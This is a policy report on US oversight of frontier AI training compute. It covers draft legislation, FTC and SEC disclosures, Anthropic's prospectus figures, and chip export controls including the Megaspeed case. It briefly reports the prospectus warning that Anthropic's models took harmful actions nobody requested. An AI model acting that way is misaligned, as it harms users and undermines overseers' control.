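
Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators under the draft would need no licence. Officials would therefore lose their simplest way to remove a poor evaluator. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act first. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

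Trahan's revision moves closer to ARI's plan. She published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Depending on the details, those disclosures could include how much computing that work uses.

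The revision would also change what states may ask for. The July bill bars them from adding requirements that developers disclose information about a model's training related to catastrophic risk. That would probably block the quarterly compute reports in California's November plan. Trahan would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which laws qualify, and companies would have good reason to litigate the question.

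### Prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Trahan's rewrite has made that timetable unlikely, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. If the bill has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

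Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Trahan's main argument for acting quickly is that existing federal oversight is "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

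### Could Congress use the figures?

Congress can ask about compute without a new law. Its committees can subpoena companies as well as agencies, and the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. On election day, Senator Ed Markey joked about having to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Lau and colleagues. Two weeks later, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department records showing how many AI chips the department had approved for named Chinese companies.

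A subpoena is still a poor substitute for regular reports. It produces one set of records, often after a long dispute, and the staff who draft it must know what to request. If they asked Cedar for the compute used to train its latest model, they could receive an accurate figure that left out synthetic data generation, failed runs and models trained for internal use.

Congress once had its own specialists for such work in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for both parties until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2023) also reports staff losses elsewhere in the legislative branch. Between 1994 and 2015 the GAO lost nearly 35 per cent of its staff and the Congressional Research Service more than 27 per cent. The staff of the House Science Committee shrank by almost 45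 per cent between 1994 and 2016.

The centre illustrates this problem with the "virtual fence" of cameras and sensors along the border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion from 2005 to 2011. Boeing built the fence, and it did not work properly. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but legislators seem to have relied on the company's assurances. A committee that received Cedar's compute figures but had nobody able to question them would be in much the same position.

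Some expertise has returned as the GAO's science and technology team has grown, from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. Its analysts could help a committee write precise questions and spot inconsistent figures, though they also cover many other technologies.

Committee staff need security clearances to read the NSA's classified model tests or a classified annex to an emergency order. But training compute figures are usually trade secrets rather than state secrets, so a committee would also need rules on who could see them, how to store them and whether staff could later work for a competitor.

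Responsibility for AI is also split among congressional committees. Saxena notes that the sponsors' original 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. A single committee could build a specialised staff and give companies one place to send sensitive material. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select committee on AI as of October, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses, then lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position.

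House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious AI failures through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it. A select or joint committee could have subpoena power, but it would also need a law requiring the Commerce Department to collect compute and spending totals and pass them on.

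## What financial records reveal about training investment

American competition and securities law have already made AI companies disclose spending figures that the FRONTIER Act would not require. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, made five companies answer questions about their AI partnerships. In October 2026 Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. They showed $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year. By an outside estimate, at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Developers have published nothing as detailed under any AI law, but the figures cannot show how much compute went into a single model.

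### The FTC's power to ask

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order a company to file "annual or special" reports and answer written questions about its business, practices, management and relations with other companies. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and it can question private companies as well as listed ones.

In January 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted to use this power on three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI developer: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google's parent, Alphabet, with Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasoning behind them, their practical effects on matters such as product releases and oversight rights, and their effects on competition. It also asked about competition for the inputs AI needs and anything the companies had told other governments.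 The FTC's published summary of these questions does not mention FLOP or the cost of individual models.

The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff published their findings in January 2025. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the announcement that such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

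### What the staff report disclosed

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. These figures came from company announcements, public accounts and press reports, so anyone could have compiled them without a legal order. The report also puts the cost of training a model in 2024 at close to $1 billion, a figure taken from a New York Times interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

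The compulsory answers were more useful for explaining how the deals worked. The developers had agreed to spend "a large portion" of each investment on their partner's cloud services, an arrangement the staff called circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud. Adding the investment to the computing bill would give $7 billion, although the developer received only $4 billion.

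The staff also found that the partnerships gave developers discounted computing, so a dollar spent under one of these deals bought more chip-hours than it would at list price. The cloud companies could see some of their partners' financial data and future infrastructure needs, which gave them a clearer view of frontier training than any government agency had at the time.

The law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the staff combined or anonymised what they published. The report cites the companies' internal papers only as "Respondent Document Submission". One cloud company wrote, for instance, that the quality of AI results depended mostly on how much training compute a developer could use. Readers cannot tell which company wrote this or how much compute it meant.

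The FTC's study took a year, and the deals changed in the meantime. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, after the companies had finished responding. Under the FTC Act, the agency can require annual reports, and its studies of the tobacco industry continued for decades. It could probably ask every large developer for yearly compute and spending totals without a new statute, though a company might challenge an order that looked more like safety regulation than competition policy. The Act also lets the FTC give confidential material to a congressional committee if it notifies the company, so a committee that asked could see more than the public did.

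### Anthropic's accounts

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), normally on Form S-1. The form includes a prospectus describing the business, its finances and its risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. SEC staff could therefore examine the company's finances for almost five months before Anthropic published the first version on 26 October.

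Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used that version to estimate how Anthropic divided its computing. The first three rows below come from the company, and the last two are the outlet's estimates.

| Billions of dollars | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total computing and infrastructure bill | 2.33 | 8.95 |
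| Cost of revenue (mainly serving paying customers) | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude (highest estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (lowest estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The estimate for 2026 starts with the $8.95 billion computing bill and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and $0.64 billion for serving free users, which leaves $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds of the bill. It is a minimum because the outlet used the highest plausible figures for both groups. The remainder covers much more than training, since Anthropic's staff and software also use Claude heavily. According to The Indian Express, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and running those agents takes computing power without training a model.

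Anthropic's compute bill grew faster over the summer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that it rose 77 per cent from the second quarter to the third, to $9.86 billion. Of that, $5.0 billion paid for short-term capacity, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. Chip-hours therefore probably rose less than spending.

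### A shared pool of chips

Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It moves work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and pays for them regardless of how it uses them, even when they sit idle.

When a company uses the same chips for training and customer service, the recorded cost of training depends on how it accounts for idle time. Suppose Anthropic rents 10,000 chips for a day at $2 an hour each, or $480,000 in total. The chips serve customers for 10 hours, train a model for 8 and stand idle for 6. If Anthropic treats the idle time as a reserve for busy periods and charges it to customer service, training costs $160,000. If it divides the idle time in proportion to use, training costs about $213,000. If it charges all the idle time to training, training costs $280,000.

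Anthropic must have some rule for dividing its computing costs, because accounting standards require it to separate the cost of revenue from research expense. It has not published that rule or a breakdown of research computing into training, experiments and internal use. The company can measure at least part of that breakdown, since it reported the share of research compute that went to safety in a sample week in July. Outsiders would find it difficult to separate these uses cleanly because they draw on a shared pool of computing, but Anthropic could publish a much better breakdown than its accounts contain.

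### Why the commitment totals differ

Anthropic left the total of its future spending commitments blank in its first prospectus, probably because it had not finished calculating it. The third quarter had ended less than four weeks before the filing, and the front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned that the information was incomplete and also left out the share price. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) called the figure redacted, which would instead suggest a trade secret. Anthropic filled in the total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November.

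By then newspapers had published several totals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) repeated a figure from Bloomberg, and Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) relied on Reuters, which had obtained details of the confidential draft.

| Total | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
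| $417 billion | Bloomberg, October | Commitments Anthropic had made since the end of 2025 |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Expected spending over a decade, from the confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | All the deals named in the first prospectus, including estimates and maximum amounts |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase contracts and leases, nearly all for computing |
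| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, later in November | A later count, leaving out a further $150–175 billion with no fixed dollar amount |

Some of the differences arose because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in October. Other differences depend on what counts as a commitment. Anthropic may pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips, but from early 2027 either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. If either does, a total that includes the full $120.5 billion will be too high.

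Anthropic may not end up owing all of its $895.4 billion in commitments, because about $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance or a building, or comes from contracts that one side can already end. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that about half of the total falls before the end of 2030, including only $69.8 billion within twelve months of September. The rest runs as far as 2045. Much of the computing capacity will serve customers, so the commitments are a poor guide to how much Anthropic will invest in training.

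### From dollars to FLOP

An overseer who knows the spending can estimate the compute it bought:

FLOP = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Assume that a chip costs $2 an hour, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and reaches 35 per cent of that in practice. Then:

1. $5.93 billion ÷ $2 = 2.97 billion chip-hours, or about 680,000 chips running day and night for six months.
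2. 2.97 billion hours × 3,600 = 1.07 × 10^13 chip-seconds.
3. 1.07 × 10^13 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

None of the three assumptions comes from Anthropic, and the answer moves in proportion to each of them.

| Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Price of $1 an hour | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| Price of $4 an hour | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation of 25 per cent | 2.7 × 10^27 |
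| Utilisation of 45 per cent | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| Peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| $4, 25 per cent and 10^15 together | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| $1, 45 per cent and 2 × 10^15 together | 1.9 × 10^28 |

The highest result is about 14 times the lowest. Price is probably the hardest to estimate, because Anthropic buys several kinds of chip under contracts of different lengths, and some of its suppliers are also investors and may offer it a discount. The doubled speed could simply be because the chips used 8-bit numbers.

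Even a more precise total would not identify a training run. The central estimate is enough money to pay for 37 runs of 10^26 FLOP, 370 runs of 10^25, or one run far larger than any that Anthropic has disclosed. It would also cover thousands of small experiments and much internal use of Claude. Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is compatible with all of this spending.

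Accounts can set an upper limit on the size of a training run. If the entire $8.95 billion had gone into a single run, on the most generous assumptions in the table, the run would have reached about 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP. That limit is far above today's legal thresholds, so it can't show that a company of Anthropic's size stayed under them, but the same method could clear smaller companies. On those assumptions, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $31 million. A company whose whole computing bill was $20 million almost certainly stayed under that threshold, unless it received free computing. Financial records are also the natural evidence for applying spending tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act.

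### SpaceX's prospectus and OpenAI's silence

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in a share sale in June 2026. Its prospectus revealed a large part of Anthropic's computing before Anthropic did. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* cites the prospectus for a contract under which Anthropic would pay up to $45 billion through May 2029, or about $1.25 billion a month over three years.

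Part of that capacity was Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips. Anthropic said it would use the site mainly to relax limits on paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, though someone who saw only the contract might have expected a huge training run. SpaceX's total spending is an even poorer guide to training than Anthropic's, because SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet and rents out chips, as well as training its own models.

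SpaceX later reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for $5.03 billion of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter without naming the supplier. The similar amounts suggest that the supplier was SpaceX, but neither company has confirmed this, and Anthropic may also have bought short-term capacity elsewhere.

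Before Anthropic listed, outsiders had to learn about most of its contracts from other companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in the filings of TeraWulf, a data-centre company. Four other companies' filings each showed part of the debt of a company that had bought Google chips to lease to Anthropic. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

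OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft filing to the SEC but has postponed its listing to 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, securities law does not require it to tell the public its revenue, computing expense, research costs or future commitments. Its investors' accounts reveal some of its finances. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported that OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit for the third quarter of 2025 by $3.1 billion. Microsoft held 27 per cent of OpenAI, so dividing the $3.1 billion by that share suggests that OpenAI lost roughly $11.5 billion that quarter. This estimate does not show how much OpenAI spent on training.

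Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses chip data to estimate that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure too combines research, training and service to customers. The gap in official information results from how OpenAI raises money, not from how capable its models are. The FTC could still send OpenAI questions.

### What auditors and the SEC check

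SEC staff read a draft prospectus to check that it meets the disclosure rules, and they can ask the company to explain or add information. They do not visit data centres or examine training logs. The front page of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

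Auditors examine the evidence more closely, comparing entries in a company's annual accounts with contracts, invoices and payments to test whether the accounts are fair. At Anthropic they would have good reason to examine how the company divides spending between serving customers and research, because the split affects how profitable the business looks. But they would be checking the spending, not what it produced, so an auditor can confirm that Anthropic paid for a billion chip-hours without knowing which model they trained. Figures for part of a year, such as the $8.95 billion, usually get a lighter review than a full audit.

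Legal liability adds to these checks, because investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration documents. A developer that declares its training compute to a regulator runs fewer risks, because no shareholder has relied on the number. Liability therefore makes published spending more trustworthy than most voluntary disclosures, although it doesn't make the figures more specific.

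### Material to whom?

A company must disclose what is material, which in American securities law means what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Lawmakers chose compute thresholds for a different purpose, so a training run can cross one without being material. At $2 an hour and 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $159 million, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill for six months. A run of 10^25 costs about $16 million. An investor could reasonably ignore either cost, but the larger run would bring a company under California's law, and the smaller would require it to notify the European Commission.

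The largest loss in the accounts is of no use to a safety regulator. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, not money spent on computing or anything else. The charge arose mainly because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company.

Companies discuss safety in a prospectus when it could cost shareholders money. In the first of the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved in unintended ways and taken harmful actions that nobody requested, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and treated alignment failures mostly as ordinary business problems. A company also doesn't have to use a risk factor to name the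 model, give the model's training compute or describe how the company responded.

Some financial disclosures matter to both investors and regulators. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that trained models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Investors care because Anthropic could lose the income. A regulator would care because a laboratory that trained on Claude's answers may have declared far too little compute. Investors can price the risk from the published estimate, but a regulator cannot identify the laboratories from it because it gives a single range for all violations.

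## Tracking compute through chip sales, cloud providers and data centres

A developer's accounts show what it spent on computing, but not which machines it used. The machines are recorded separately in invoices, customs declarations, leases and electricity bills, most of which are held by other companies. American officials have used these records mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. In their best-known case, they investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for two years before blacklisting it in November 2026. They have still not published an account of where its chips went. Also in November 2026, a House committee released licence records covering nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department began to regulate who may rent chips in foreign data centres.

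### From the factory to the customer

An AI chip usually starts at a TSMC factory in Taiwan, which makes it to the designer's plans. A packaging company then assembles and tests it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for both kinds of company. A November 2026 rule also requires them to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

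Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into machines for cloud companies. Its public accounts don't reliably show where the chips end up, because they list revenue by the customer's billing location. Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, but the company said many customers billed there were buying for the United States and other Western countries (Malay Mail, *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns*, 2025).

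Internal Megaspeed papers obtained by Reuters show the later steps. The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed bought servers from Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist. It arranged space in data centres across South-East Asia. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, then paid for computing power.

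These papers allow a rough count of chips. One entry records a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, a plausible price for a rack of 72 chips. If each system was such a rack, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, though they amend the same agreement and may overlap. The papers do not identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

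| Step | Record it leaves | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and packager | Production orders, checks on the designer | Later buyers |
| Chip designer | Invoices to direct customers | Delivery address, resale |
| Server maker | Orders, serial numbers, shipping papers | Where the buyer moves the servers |
| Customs | Quantity, value, declared importer | Smuggled or mislabelled goods |
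| Cloud provider or data centre | Leases, inventories, chip-hours sold, power use | The customer's own clients, and what they run |
| Cloud customer | Contracts and payments | Other companies that share the capacity |

Different companies in several countries hold these records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that would track each chip from production to its current owner. The registry would be part of a system for halting large training runs, so many governments that would accept a registry might reject the rest.

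### What officials knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, in 2023 and soon began buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, opened an investigation in 2024. That September, American officials visited a data centre used by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and found some of the chips still in their boxes, which made them suspect that the chips might be going on to China. They had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*.

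Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes the investigation using a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

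Megaspeed continued to receive chips despite the no-sell list. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or $45,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The chips may have come through server makers or from earlier orders. Nvidia said that month that it had asked the government whether to stop supplying Megaspeed and that officials had said no, which is hard to reconcile with the list.

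Nvidia had meanwhile sent people to count the chips at 12 sites owned by eight companies in three countries, and in November 2025 it declared that every chip was where it should be. Bloomberg compared the count Nvidia had given the government with trade records and found that the count was 50,000 chips too low. Two of the eight data-centre companies said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had since found the missing chips in other warehouses, but it would not give a number.

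Fifty thousand H100-class chips can pass California's training-compute threshold in about two months, so the discrepancy was large enough to hide a frontier training run. It came to light because Malaysian customs officials had kept a separate count for their own purposes. The supplier's inventory alone would have looked complete to investigators.

### From Commerce to Justice

In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, and then asked Kessler's investigators for a meeting. The investigators declined, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. But in the following weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources, BIS staff had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and they could not mention Megaspeed in outside correspondence. Late that year the Justice Department asked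 BIS to pause while it pursued a criminal case.

According to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, officials found the handover unusual because Commerce had spent months on the case and could have restricted Megaspeed's purchases without a prosecution. Commerce can blacklist a company because of a risk, without having to prove a crime as a prosecutor must, so the pause delayed the quicker remedy. Nothing published so far establishes that Nvidia's approach caused the pause, and BIS says it enforces the rules strictly.

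IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reports that other agencies had proposed blacklisting Megaspeed, but Commerce did not act. The pressure became public in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the suspicion groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the list.

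On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which Commerce will probably refuse (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The official reason was a "significant risk" of diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*), so the listing is not a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed and Alibaba both deny that it did.

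Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that Commerce had left "Footnote 4" out of its Megaspeed listing. That label extends a blacklisting to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Nearly all Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect. A BIS spokesman replied that sending advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The bureau seems to be right about the most powerful chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* identifies weaker chips as the more likely gap.

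Blacklisting a company cuts off its future supply of chips but does not locate the ones it already has. Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December that to his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", in a statement published by CBS News as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Two days later he told a Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent press reports raised new questions. One of those reports placed restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed, although the company had said their inquiry was over.

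BIS has few staff for this kind of work. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the agency made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, but those checks covered every type of controlled export. Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more leads than they could handle. The president's budget would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

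### Congress publishes the export licences

An exporter that needs a licence must tell BIS who is buying the chips and how many. The Export Control Reform Act keeps these applications confidential but lets the responsible congressional committees see them. A committee can publish them if it decides secrecy would be against the national interest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee used that power on 19 November 2026. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to Chinese companies, with the support of the committee's senior Democrat. The two chipmakers had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*. The Standard's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000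 AI chips to China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

These figures are specific enough to estimate training capacity. Most of the chips were Nvidia H200s or AMD chips of a similar class, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, Tencent's 150,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

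But the approvals do not show that any chips were delivered. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the records mark the orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The release also leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips made in China. The buyers' identities are uncertain too, since Mast said that two of the intended recipients were fake companies. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that BIS had made licences conditional on the buyer screening its own customers and on independent testing in the United States. The tests concern the chip's performance and security, so they would not expose a false buyer.

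The committee therefore obtained only an upper limit on one legal channel, half a year after the last entry. It got the files because export law gave it a right to them, whereas it had no such right to the Defense Production Act reports of 2024. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would go further and let Congress block sales of AI chips to adversaries. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

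### Who is renting the chips

Until November 2026, American controls restricted shipping an advanced chip to a Chinese company but largely allowed the company to rent the same chip in Malaysia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. One way to find out who is renting such chips is a know-your-customer rule requiring cloud providers to identify their clients, as banks already must.

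In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify who their foreign customers were and how they paid. Providers and resellers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. From those reports, the government would have learned how the chips were used as well as who used them. The rule was still not final when President Biden left office, and it would not have covered an independent foreign provider such as Megaspeed.

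The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts foreign providers by controlling the chips sent to them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to one owned by such a company. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers counts as about 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

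Frontier training uses far more than 750 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, but a company could still rent 700 from each of several unconnected ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this kind of splitting as the main weakness of customer checks, since no provider can see a customer's total use. Splitting is a smaller problem for one large training run, which works best on chips with fast connections, than for many small jobs.

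The supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them, and keep a record of the answers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies that benefit through a middleman such as Apex. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

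Providers can answer part of the government's request fairly easily. Ansari points out that they already record chip types, chip-hours and power for billing. Ansari also describes a proposal for warnings when a customer nears a threshold, which would not require access to the customer's data or code. Ownership is harder to establish, as the long dispute over who controlled Megaspeed suggests.

Suppliers also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly, so BIS may get a regularly updated record of their chips in those countries. None of this requires anyone to report a training run. However, the rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips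 Abroad* (2026). To claim that exemption, a provider will need to know something about what its customer runs.

### Checking where a chip is

A customs record gives a chip's location on one day. Location verification aims to check it repeatedly, and the most discussed method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the city. A smuggler cannot make the chip seem closer by changing the timing, because the reply can only be delayed.

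The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before export, and make exporters report signs of diversion. *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval on 26 March. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were trying to add language from this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported including chip restrictions.

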